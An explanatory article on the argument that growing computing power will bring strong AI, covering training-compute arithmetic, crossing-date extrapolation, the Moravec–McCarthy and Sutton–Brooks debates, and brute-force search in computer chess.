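# Computing power as a route to strong AI, and forecasts based on its growth

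## The argument from growing computing power

Since the 1970s, some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have held that the main thing their machines lack is computing power. Computers have grown faster and cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades. If lack of power is the main obstacle, this growth will remove it, and anyone who knows the growth rate and how much more power is needed can work out roughly when. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge all argued this way, and forecasters in the 2020s still do, with better data.

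The argument predicts strong AI, which here means a machine with human-level general intelligence. Much of the recent literature calls this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The definition is loose, and forecasts can differ by decades depending on how it is interpreted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two targets sound nearly alike.

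Philosophers use "strong AI" in another sense. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, and argued against it. He imagined himself in a room, matching Chinese symbols by rule so skilfully that his written answers pass for a native speaker's, although he understands none of them. Whether or not he is right, his argument doesn't affect the forecasts, because they concern behaviour, which he grants while denying the understanding. He also assumes that he can work through the rules as fast as the conversation demands. The argument from computing power is about how many steps that would take and what machine could complete them in time.

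### Operations, speeds and amounts

Researchers count computing work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, which are the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second. FLOP measures an amount, like kilometres, while FLOP/s measures a speed, like kilometres per hour, and many mistakes in this subject come from comparing one with the other. "Compute" is the informal word for computing resources measured either way.

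The amount of computation used to train a model can be estimated by multiplying the chips' speed by the time they ran. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps the main public database of AI systems, gives an example in its methods guide, *Estimation*. The developers of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, reported using about 2,500 chip-days on V100 processors, the equivalent of 2,500 chips running for one day. The V100's peak speed is 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but real training runs reach perhaps 30 to 50 per cent of the peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI assumes 30 per cent. Multiplying 2,500 chip-days by 86,400 seconds per day, the peak speed and 30 per cent gives about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

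That figure is ImageGPT's training compute, the work done to produce the model. During training, a program processes large quantities of data and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference compute is the work the finished model does each time somebody uses it. As a rule of thumb, a language model of the 2020s takes about two operations per parameter to process one token (a word or a piece of a word). Learning from a token takes about three times as many, because the program must also work backwards through the network to find the adjustments. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text would need 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train and 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it handles in use, so training it would take as much computing as using it to process three trillion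 tokens.

"Enough computing power for strong AI" may mean enough to run such a machine, which is a matter of speed, or enough to produce one, which is a matter of total computation. Comparisons with the brain usually start from its speed, so they don't directly show how much computation is needed to produce such a machine. Training compute is also only part of what goes into producing a model. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines it as the operations needed to train the final version of a system, which leaves out the experiments and failed attempts that led to that version.

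### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If the yearly factor is g, the doubling time is log 2 / log g years, which is twelve months when g is 2 and a little over five months when g is 5. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that people tend to expect change to be linear and so underestimate this kind of growth, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth together. In the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the last step adds 8, which is everything that had accumulated before it.

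Such series are hard to read on a chart with an ordinary linear scale. One 2010 language model in Epoch AI's database took 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to train. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, that of xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶. On a linear chart a metre high with Grok 4 at the top, the older model would stand about as tall as an atom. A logarithmic scale gives every factor of ten the same height, so at a centimetre for each, the two models would be about ten centimetres apart. Poleg plots the record this way in *Frontier training compute*. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on this scale, which makes extrapolation very tempting because it seems to require only extending the line.

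### The premises and the crossing date

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set out the argument as they found it in Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge. Hardware will keep improving exponentially and within several decades will supply cheap processing power beyond that of a human brain. Once it does, somebody will probably write the software for human-level AI within two decades. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. Shulman and Sandberg stated the argument in order to examine it, and a more general version makes the joints easier to see:

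1. The compute available for the largest training run grows by a steady factor g each year.
2. Some finite amount of compute, R, is enough to produce strong AI, given suitable methods.
3. Suitable methods exist by the time somebody can afford R.

Therefore strong AI arrives after T = log(R/C₀) / log(g) years, where C₀ is the compute available today.

After t years the available compute is C₀ × gᵗ. Setting this equal to R, taking logarithms of both sides and solving for t gives the formula. The base of the logarithm makes no difference.

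If C₀ is Grok 4's training compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and R is 10³⁰ FLOP, compute must grow by a factor of 2,000. This value of R is an arbitrary round number. The table gives the waiting time at four growth rates and the added delay if the true R is a thousand times larger.

| Yearly growth, g | Doubling time | Years until 10³⁰ FLOP | Extra years if R is 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 24 months | 21.9 | 19.9 |
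| 2 | 12 months | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 5.2 months | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The slowest rate is that of Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The factor of 5 is roughly Epoch AI's measurement of growth in the training compute of leading language models since 2020. The factor of 10 comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and describes "effective" training compute, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware. These examples show how the formula behaves and are not forecasts. Nobody knows that R is 10³⁰, and a different value would have produced different, equally precise-looking years.

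An error in R by a factor of k moves the forecast date by log k / log g years, whatever the values of R and C₀ (last column). The faster compute grows, the smaller the shift. A thousandfold error moves the date by about ten years if compute doubles annually, and by a little over four if it grows fivefold annually. This is why a forecaster with only a very vague idea of R can still name a decade.

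Large errors in the inputs can still shift the date by years. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) lists amounts of compute a working AGI might use, from 100,000 human brains' worth down to a ten-thousandth of one, a range of nine orders of magnitude. If R is equally uncertain, the dates spread over 30 years at g = 2, 13 years at g = 5 and 9 years at g = 10. The starting point, C₀, is uncertain too. Epoch AI gives its least certain estimates of training compute, including GPT-4's, a margin of error of 31 times in either direction. An error of that size in C₀ would shift the date by five years at g = 2 and by about two at g = 5.

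Errors in g have a different effect, because they lengthen or shorten the whole interval in proportion. Epoch AI puts recent growth at a factor of 4 to 6 per year. If R is 10³⁰, the crossing is then 4.2 to 5.5 years away, a difference that hardly matters. If R is 10³⁶, it is 12.0 to 15.4 years away, and the range widens further as R increases.

A change in the growth rate along the way affects the forecast more. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year for three years and then slows to the pace of Moore's law. It grows by a factor of 125 in the first three years, and the remaining factor of 16 takes four doublings at two years each, so the crossing comes after 11 years instead of 4.7. Such a slowdown is possible because, according to Epoch AI, most of the growth since 2010 has come from increased spending, and budgets don't double on a fixed schedule. A possible slowdown also helps explain why,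 as Sarma and colleagues complain, modest changes in the assumptions of such models can move their predictions by decades. Delaying the crossing by 20 years would take an error in R of almost fourteen orders of magnitude at constant fivefold growth, but only a factor of a thousand at the pace of Moore's law.

### Necessary, sufficient and pace-setting

People who cite the growth of compute as a reason to expect strong AI soon may mean that compute is necessary for it, that compute is sufficient for it, or that compute is the factor that determines how fast progress is. One can accept any of these claims and doubt the others. The first premise doesn't depend on any of them, because it concerns chips and money and could be true even if strong AI were impossible.

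Necessity is the easiest of these claims to believe. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes compute as "a critical ingredient" of AI development, and few people would object. A machine doing a million operations a second would need some sixteen trillion years to repeat Grok 4's training run, so no amount of insight could have made that method work on such a machine. But this shows only that one method needs a great deal of compute. It is much harder to show that strong AI needs R, because that would mean no method that needs less compute exists, or at least that nobody will find one in time.

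None of the three premises requires R to be necessary for strong AI. If R is sufficient and the methods are ready, strong AI can arrive by the crossing date, T, but the premises also allow that a clever programmer could build it earlier with less computing power. Strictly, then, T is a latest date. Readers who treat it as the expected date, or who are reassured because it is far off, have added the assumption that R is necessary.

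The second premise needs only a weak form of sufficiency, namely that some procedure exists that would produce strong AI in a finite number of operations, whether or not anyone knows it. If brains work by computation, they make this plausible, because they have general intelligence despite limited resources. But a brain is direct evidence only about the computation needed to run an intelligence. An estimate of R must also include the computation used in the learning, and perhaps the evolution, that produced the brain.

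Enthusiasts sometimes go further and claim that once the hardware is powerful enough, the intelligence will follow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set two conditions for extrapolating a trend to strong AI: progress on the chosen measure must be predictable, and a given level of the measure must robustly imply that strong AI has arrived. Compute largely meets the first condition. The enthusiasts' claim assumes it also meets the second, but Sarma and colleagues judge that the step from brain-equivalent compute to AGI is "assumed rather than demonstrated". Because this stronger claim is in doubt, the argument depends mostly on its third premise, which would otherwise be unnecessary.

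The pace-setting claim enters the argument at that premise. Strong AI needs both R and the methods to use it. If R becomes affordable in T꜀ years and suitable methods exist in Tₘ years, strong AI arrives after the larger of the two, so compute sets the pace only if T꜀ is larger. If the methods are 30 years away, the date is the same whether R becomes affordable in 11 years or in 3.3, and measuring g more carefully does not improve the forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argues more generally in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that a forecaster may know one fact that helps to shape the future, but the answer usually depends on several others, and ignorance of any one of them can make the forecast wrong.

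Proponents have mostly dealt with this by assuming a short delay. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, a theorist of machine intelligence, described the field's optimism as resting on the belief that a single computer would match the brain's raw power in 20 to 30 years and that software "will not lag far behind". Shulman and Sandberg's paper allows two decades for the software. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg's summary of their talk, allows 30 years. Neither number is supported by a calculation, yet the choice between them affects the forecast more than anything in the table. At g = 5 the illustrative crossing comes after 4.7 years. Adding two decades for the software moves the outer limit to 24.7 years, and the growth of compute accounts for less than a fifth of that time.

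The third premise could come true by luck, if researchers happened to finish their work in time. It becomes much more credible if compute itself helps to produce the methods, because cheap computing lets people try many more ideas. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models better software as the result of two inputs, the labour of designing algorithms and the compute for testing them. It assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. On that assumption, if compute stopped growing, progress would slow but continue as long as researchers could still find better algorithms with the machines they already had.

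## Raw power or better ideas: Moravec, McCarthy and Sutton

The idea that cheap computing would help people find the methods, as well as run them, appears in one of the earliest statements of the argument, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976). In May 1976 Hans Moravec was a graduate student at Stanford University, working on computer vision for robots. He told his colleagues in the paper that their machines were about a million times too weak and that this lack of power was misdirecting their research. His adviser, John McCarthy, who had named the field of artificial intelligence, disagreed in writing within three weeks.

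### A million times too slow

Moravec began with octopuses, crows and apes, which can all solve unfamiliar problems although their lineages separated very long ago. He described an octopus that worked out how to pull the cork from a fishbowl and eat the lobster inside. He argued that if evolution had arrived at intelligence several times by trial and error, building it need not be as hard as people assumed. The animals nearest to humans in intelligence all have very large nervous systems. He made two rough estimates of the gap in computing power between a human brain and the PDP-10, the laboratory's main computer, one from the visual system and one from the number of neurons. Each estimate was a factor of about a million.

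He compared AI to early aviation. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but inventors with weak engines, such as Samuel Langley with his steam-powered aircraft, found it "heartbreakingly difficult". With enough power even a shingle will fly, and engineers learn aerodynamics fastest once they have something in the air to improve. AI researchers couldn't run the obvious methods on their computers, so they spent their time looking for ones that needed less computation, often with no evidence that any existed. With more power they could try rival schemes that were too slow to run in 1976, and use the results to improve them.

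The comparison depends on the shingle, because an engine only helps if the object it powers already produces some lift, however badly. Moravec believed that AI already had methods that corresponded to the shingle. He wrote that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that only the hardware made them impractical, but he did not list them.

His plan for closing the gap depended on falling prices. The cost of an electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years, and he expected the new market for microprocessors to make it fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. A small computer somewhat weaker than the PDP-10 cost about $1,000. He estimated that a million of them would equal a brain, so the hardware would have cost a billion dollars in 1976 and would cost a million in 1986. At the old rate the same fall would have taken fifteen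 years, so he was assuming that progress would speed up.

Much of the essay is about connecting computers so that they can work on the same problem. Moravec adapted a network by the engineer K. E. Batcher that sorts messages by destination, so that every processor can send one at every step. He calculated that it would deliver messages among 1,024 processors in one or two microseconds. He thought a thousand processors would be enough if each was big and fast. He also sketched a version of Lisp, a programming language popular in AI, in which a processor evaluating a function passes each argument to another free processor. A program that keeps branching, such as a search through possible moves, would then spread across the machine.

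### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, saw no guarantee that the existing ideas in AI would produce human-level intelligence, or even human-level vision, with a billion times the computing power of the time. That was a thousand times more than Moravec had asked for. McCarthy thought that existing computers, "well enough programmed", could achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase, which is compatible with the claim that computing power determines how fast AI advances.

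McCarthy's apparent pessimism about missing breakthroughs and apparent optimism about existing hardware both follow from his belief that researchers mainly lacked understanding. Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) presents McCarthy's estimate of the breakthroughs needed as a joke: two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy had no proof of either opinion. Nobody could show in 1976 that a PDP-10 was capable of human-level intelligence, and that is still true.

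McCarthy was also unimpressed by the animals. Evolution can only reach some of the designs that an engineer can reach, he wrote, so the fact that animals think with neurons is no argument for building machines out of them. (He added that he might have misread Moravec on this point.)

McCarthy called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false" and used Moravec's own figures against it. By those figures, a PDP-10 takes 160 seconds to apply one simple operation, such as subtracting the local average brightness, to every point of a million-point image. The human visual system applies about a thousand such operations, so processing one image fully would take 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. McCarthy remarked that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. On the KL-10, a newer machine, the job would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. If Moravec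 knew a brute-force solution to vision, he could write the program, leave it running over a weekend and show everyone the result.

### Running it slowly

This is a strong test because a slow computer with enough memory can run any program that a fast one can and get the same answer later. A computer that is a million times slower takes a million times as long, so anyone who blames the hardware for a missing result should be able to produce that result slowly. If nobody can write a program that interprets a photograph in two days, something other than speed is missing. Nobody in the 1970s produced such a program, so McCarthy was right on this point.

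Slow demonstrations later provided some of the best evidence for Moravec's side. By 1980 a robot, the Stanford Cart, could find its way through an obstacle course by stereoscopic vision, although it took five hours to cover 30 metres, according to *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000). In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) judged that 10,000 MIPS would be enough to find three-dimensional objects in clutter, because existing programs could do it in about an hour at 10 MIPS. The same work takes less than four seconds at 10,000 MIPS. He couldn't extend these estimates to much harder tasks, because "research careers are too short, and computer memories too small".

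He identified the test's weakness with that remark. The test applies to a finished program, and a program that learns isn't finished until it has worked through its examples. If the vision program had to learn from a million images at 160,000 seconds each, it would need about 5,000 years. The difference between running and training is also large for a language model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. Given enough storage, a computer doing a million operations a second could run the trained model at one token every 2.3 days, and people willing to wait could see that it worked. Training the model on the same computer would take 19 billion years, so a slow demonstration in 1976 could not have shown that this method works.

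Researchers also need results soon enough to learn from them. If each run took two days, a researcher with sole use of a PDP-10 could test fewer than 200 versions of a program in a year. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. At 1 MIPS the run would have taken almost five years, and few people would have started it unless they were already sure of the outcome. McCarthy's test therefore refutes the claim that researchers already knew the solutions, but it does little to refute the claim that faster machines would help them find the solutions sooner.

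### Thirty years at one MIPS

If computing power determines how fast AI advances, progress should have been slow while researchers had weak computers and faster once they had better ones. Moravec claimed in 1998 that this had happened. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but an AI program still had only about 1 MIPS to run on. The first AI centres had owned some of the largest machines of their day. As enthusiasm and money ran out, researchers moved to cheaper computers instead of faster ones, from large shared machines in the 1970s to $100,000 Vaxes in the early 1980s and then to $10,000 workstations, all providing about 1 MIPS.

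After 1990 the computing power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same years programs became able to read print and transcribe speech, and robot vehicles drove long distances across country. The methods also changed. Reading programs on 10-MIPS machines used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, while later programs with over 100 MIPS learned unusual typefaces from examples.

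The dates fit Moravec's argument, but the economist Robin Hanson doubted that they showed it was right. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) asked whose computer mattered. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI enormously by giving supercomputers to a few people and sacking everyone else. If it was the best machine that any AI researcher could use, Moravec had to show that this machine, too, had been stuck near 1 MIPS. Hanson also pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because they considered them limited by processor speed. They had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and progress on such problems need not follow improvements in hardware at all.

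Moravec replied that confiscating the equipment of 99 per cent of AI sites would give the rest a hundred times as much power, equal to about seven years of ordinary progress, but that the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson countered that with a tenth of the money and a hundredth of the people, each remaining person would still have ten times as much as before. Moravec admitted that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but he still thought that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" in the conditions of the time.

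He then worked out a simple model, which assumes that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, an ordinary research computer starts at 100 MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary computers reach the threshold in year 20. If half of them leave and the rest get machines twice as powerful, they reach it in year 19. If only ten remain, each with a $10 million supercomputer, they reach it in year 14. Concentrating resources a hundredfold gains only six or seven years, because steady doubling would soon have supplied the same power anyway.

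All these dates assume that the remaining researchers make every necessary discovery in time, and Moravec didn't believe that ten people could. "A lot of the contributions depend on luck," he wrote, and more people trying means more chances to be lucky. This is a large concession, because it makes progress depend on the number of people trying out ideas as well as on hardware. Hanson answered that the model needed a formula for how many successful trials a given mixture of people and machines would produce. Without some penalty for crowding, he added, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

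They never settled the question of knowledge. Moravec agreed that intelligence would take terabytes of it as well as processing power. When Hanson asked whether faster hardware would supply those terabytes, Moravec hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay to gather the data. Language models were later trained on text from the internet.

### The parallel machines of the 1980s

By the time of this exchange, governments and companies had already tried Moravec's strategy of linking many processors. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran the Fifth Generation project from 1982 to 1992 to build parallel computers for logical inference. Its engineers hoped these would lead to machines that could converse, translate and give expert advice. They built working parallel computers and a language for programming them, but did not achieve those larger goals, and ordinary workstations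 had meanwhile caught up with much of the special hardware. The result is hard to interpret as a test of raw power because the project tied its hardware to one theory, that intelligence is mainly logical deduction. Critics of raw power can blame that theory, while supporters can answer that the machines were still far too weak.

The American company Thinking Machines built the Connection Machine, and several AI laboratories received a version called the CM-2, with 4,096 tiny processors linked in a grid. In his replies to Hanson, Moravec described a sabbatical at the company in 1992, when he tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot-mapping program onto the machine. The program had to keep realigning two separate grids, and communication between the processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk. He said that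 other users had the same experience and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories saw very little use. He had designed his 1976 network to avoid such slow communication.

The programmes tested whether AI researchers could get ahead of the computer industry by building special hardware, and in the 1980s they mostly couldn't. They didn't test what researchers could do with a brain's worth of computing, which Moravec estimated in 1998 at 100 million MIPS, two and a half million times what he got from the CM-2. Moravec said that special hardware usually took about five years to become usable, and by then general-purpose computers offered the same power for less. He allowed some exceptions, including the graphics hardware then appearing in personal computers. Parallel computing eventually reached AI through graphics hardware. The V100 chips that trained ImageGPT, for example, belong to a line of graphics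 processors.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known modern statement of Moravec's side comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) claimed that seventy years of AI research had repeated one pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but progress levels off and a general method that uses far more computation eventually overtakes theirs. He attributed this to the falling price of computing. Researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, but far more becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. Methods that can use the extra computation improve with it, and Sutton named two kinds that seem to do so without limit, search and learning.

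In 1997, a chess machine that relied on deep search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves succeeded at Go. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs containing expert knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers designed detectors for edges and other features by hand, then replaced them with neural networks that learn their own.

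Sutton's position is more careful than Moravec's was in 1976, because he didn't claim that anyone already had the solutions. In his account the breakthroughs came when massive computation was available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Finding the means took people with ideas, who had to work out how to apply statistical models to speech and how to make a program learn from playing itself. His lesson is about which ideas to look for. His evidence is a list of successes that he picked himself. He didn't count the general methods that received more computing and still failed, or measure how much the computing contributed. Hanson's complaint about selected fields applies here too, though with less force, since general methods with more computing also succeeded in language processing, where knowledge had seemed so important.

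The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that AI still relied on human ingenuity, which had moved to other parts of the work. The networks that succeeded at labelling images were convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters at every position in the picture. Their designers had built in the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere, and a network that had to learn this for itself would need vastly more computation. People also choose the structure of each network, plan its training and label its examples. When they leave something out, the system performs worse. Brooks mentioned a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a speed-limit sign, an error no human would make, because people know that stop signs are red.

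He also objected to the resources this approach required. Moore's law was slowing, only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, and a self-driving car's computers drew about 2,500 watts while a human brain needs 20. He concluded that researchers should count everything a method requires, including human effort elsewhere.

Brooks and Sutton disagree less about convolution than they seem to, since Sutton himself listed it among the few things still built into modern vision networks. They disagree about whether such built-in knowledge will keep shrinking. The vision researcher Samuel Albanie, whom New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026) quotes at length, spent months at Oxford designing specialised network structures. In early 2021 a simple system with far more training compute overtook them. His experience favours Sutton and comes from the field Brooks had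 used as his main example, though it is only one person's. Brooks was partly right about costs, since most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending, but the expense he called unsustainable has not yet stopped the companies.

Sutton does not cite the bitter lesson as a reason to build ever larger language models, though many people do. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that general methods had "just totally won" against hand-built knowledge, but he was unsure whether language models counted as an example. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they also absorb enormous amounts of human knowledge, which he had warned against in his essay. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel suggested that a language model could serve as the starting point for such learning. Sutton answered that this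 was possible in principle, but that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it. He also described the bitter lesson as an observation about one seventy-year period that need not hold for the next seventy, which makes it a weaker basis for forecasts.

Sutton's criticism applies mainly to models that only imitate. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he thinks such models can't separate their good new ideas from bad ones, but he credits the mathematics system AlphaProof and the programming system Claude Code with "true discovery". These systems can check a proof or run a program and keep what works. Developers now routinely add such checks and further training by trial and error to their language models, so his criticism applies mainly to only part of the current technology.

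Sutton said in the interview for IBM's *Der Mann, der der KI das Lernen beigebracht hat* that more computing power helps but isn't the core of intelligence. He estimates that language models have captured roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. In July 2026 he and Javed, a former student, announced a company called Oak Lab to work on agents that never stop learning. The company aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, the same figure Brooks had given for the human brain, 钟 (2026) reported in *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*.

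## Brute-force search in games

Moravec's claim in 1976 that AI already had brute-force solutions was wrong about vision but nearly right about chess. The mathematician Claude Shannon published an article on programming a computer for chess in 1950, and Alan Turing devised a complete procedure soon afterwards. No machine could run it, so people carried it out by hand. According to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), choosing a move took them 15 to 30 minutes, and the procedure looked only two moves ahead. A computer from 2017 would finish in under five milliseconds. The machine that beat the world champion in 1997 still chose its moves in basically the same way, so chess is a good example of what more speed does for an existing method.

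### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

A chess program starts from the position on the board and generates every legal move, then every reply to each move, then every answer to each reply. These positions form a tree, and programmers measure its depth in half-moves, which are single turns by one player.

If the tree reached the end of every possible game, the program could mark each final position as a win, a draw or a loss and work backwards. A position is worth as much as the best position the program can move to if it is the program's turn, or the worst position for the program if it is the opponent's turn, because the opponent will choose that one. This procedure is called minimax, and a program using it on a complete tree would play perfectly.

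A game tree with b legal moves per position and a depth of d half-moves ends in b^d positions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives typical values for chess of b = 35 and d = 80, which makes about 10¹²³ sequences of moves. No computer could examine them all, so programs stop after a few half-moves and use an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is. The simplest version adds up the values of the pieces. Better ones also score features such as the safety of the king and take a weighted sum of the scores. Such formulas are unreliable in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so programs usually play out the captures before evaluating the position.

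Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as minimax with much less work. Suppose a program playing White has found that move A leaves it a pawn ahead even after Black's best reply. It then searches move B and finds that one of Black's replies wins a knight for nothing. B is already worse than A, so the program can drop it without checking whether Black has even better replies.

The program can reject a move once it finds one good reply, so at every second level of the tree it can often examine one move instead of 35. The saving is greatest if it always examines the best move first. The number of final positions then falls from b^d to b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1, or roughly b^(d/2), where ⌈d/2⌉ and ⌊d/2⌋ are half of d rounded up and down. If the program examines the worst moves first, it saves nothing, so programmers work hard at guessing a good order.

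In a search eight half-moves deep, perfect move ordering cuts the number of final positions to examine from 2.25 trillion to about 3 million. Belle, a chess machine built at Bell Laboratories in the late 1970s, could examine 160,000 positions per second, so it would have needed more than five months without the reduction and 19 seconds with it.

### What a deeper search is worth

In chess, searching one half-move deeper multiplies the work by 35 without pruning, and by the square root of 35, or about 5.9, on average with perfect pruning. A computer that doubles in speed every 18 months takes 2.6 doublings, or almost four years, to become 5.9 times faster. Exponential growth in speed therefore increases a chess program's search depth only linearly, by one half-move about every four years.

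Ken Thompson, who built Belle with Joe Condon, measured how much playing strength each extra half-move of search added by making Belle play copies of itself that differed only in search depth. Belle had special circuits for generating moves and scoring positions, and cost $17,000. The Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* contrasts Thompson and Condon's approach with that of programmers who tried to make computers recognise patterns and plan as people do.

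Results like these are usually given in Elo points, the rating scale of competitive chess. A player who is D points stronger has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64 per cent, and a 200-point lead gives 76 per cent. In the experiment published in 1982, which covered depths from three to eight half-moves, each extra half-move added an average of 246 points, compared with 217 in another experiment published in 1983. Strength seemed to rise almost linearly with depth, so exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear growth in skill.

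*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) showed that these experiments were too small to establish how straight the line was. Each pair of Belles had played only 20 games. A score of 15 out of 20 suggests a lead of about 190 points, but by Heinz's margin of error the true lead could be anywhere from about 40 to 480. Heinz ran 14,650 games between versions of Fritz 6, a strong commercial program, that differed by one half-move. Searching seven half-moves instead of six gained 169 points, but searching twelve instead of eleven gained only 84. The deeper version lost about as often as before, but more of its games ended in draws. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, the gains must eventually shrink, because deeper searches leave fewer mistakes to exploit.

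### Deep Blue

In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, writes that one of the original goals of the project that led to Deep Blue was to find out what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. Deep Blue had 480 custom chess chips and could examine 200 million positions per second, 1,250 times as many as Belle. In May 1997 it beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by 3½ to 2½.

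At three minutes per move, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions. That is enough for a complete search of six half-moves without pruning, or twelve with perfect pruning. Ken Thompson had estimated from his experiments that 12 or 13 half-moves would be enough to compete for the world title, though he later admitted that his calculation was very rough. This was a successful forecast from computing power, for a problem where the method was already known.

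A factor of 1,250 allows about four more half-moves of search, which at 217 points each would have added almost 870 points. Belle's rating was probably around 2,300, and Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, put Deep Blue at a little over 2,700, a gain of only about 400. Diminishing returns explain part of the shortfall. Matches between copies of one program may also exaggerate the value of depth, because the deeper copy's search covers everything its opponent's does and a little more.

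Deep Blue also contained a great deal of chess knowledge. Its evaluation function scored about 8,000 features of a position, and it could consult prepared openings and a database of about 700,000 games by strong players. Moravec attributed forty years of progress in computer chess to "a handful of good ideas", stored openings and endings, well-adjusted scores and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences machines could explore. Sutton counted the match as a victory for search over human knowledge, which is a fair description of which approach won, although Deep Blue used both.

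Moravec also took the result as support for his estimate of the human brain's computing power. He estimated that the chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and Moravec could have explained a ratio ten times higher or lower just as easily.

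### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Neil Thompson, who led the 2022 study and is not the Thompson who built Belle, wanted to know whether the pattern in chess was typical. He and his colleagues collected records of computing power and performance in five fields and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation that computing power accounts for | Data points |
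|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% | 22 |
| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| BP's exploratory offshore drilling | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

Thompson and colleagues concluded that linear improvements in these fields take exponential increases in computing power. In weather forecasting, this is partly because halving a model's blocks of air in all three dimensions requires eight times as many blocks. But the evidence is uneven. The protein result depends on five systems, and the oil result on one company, after the researchers dropped three others whose data were too sparse or looked wrong.

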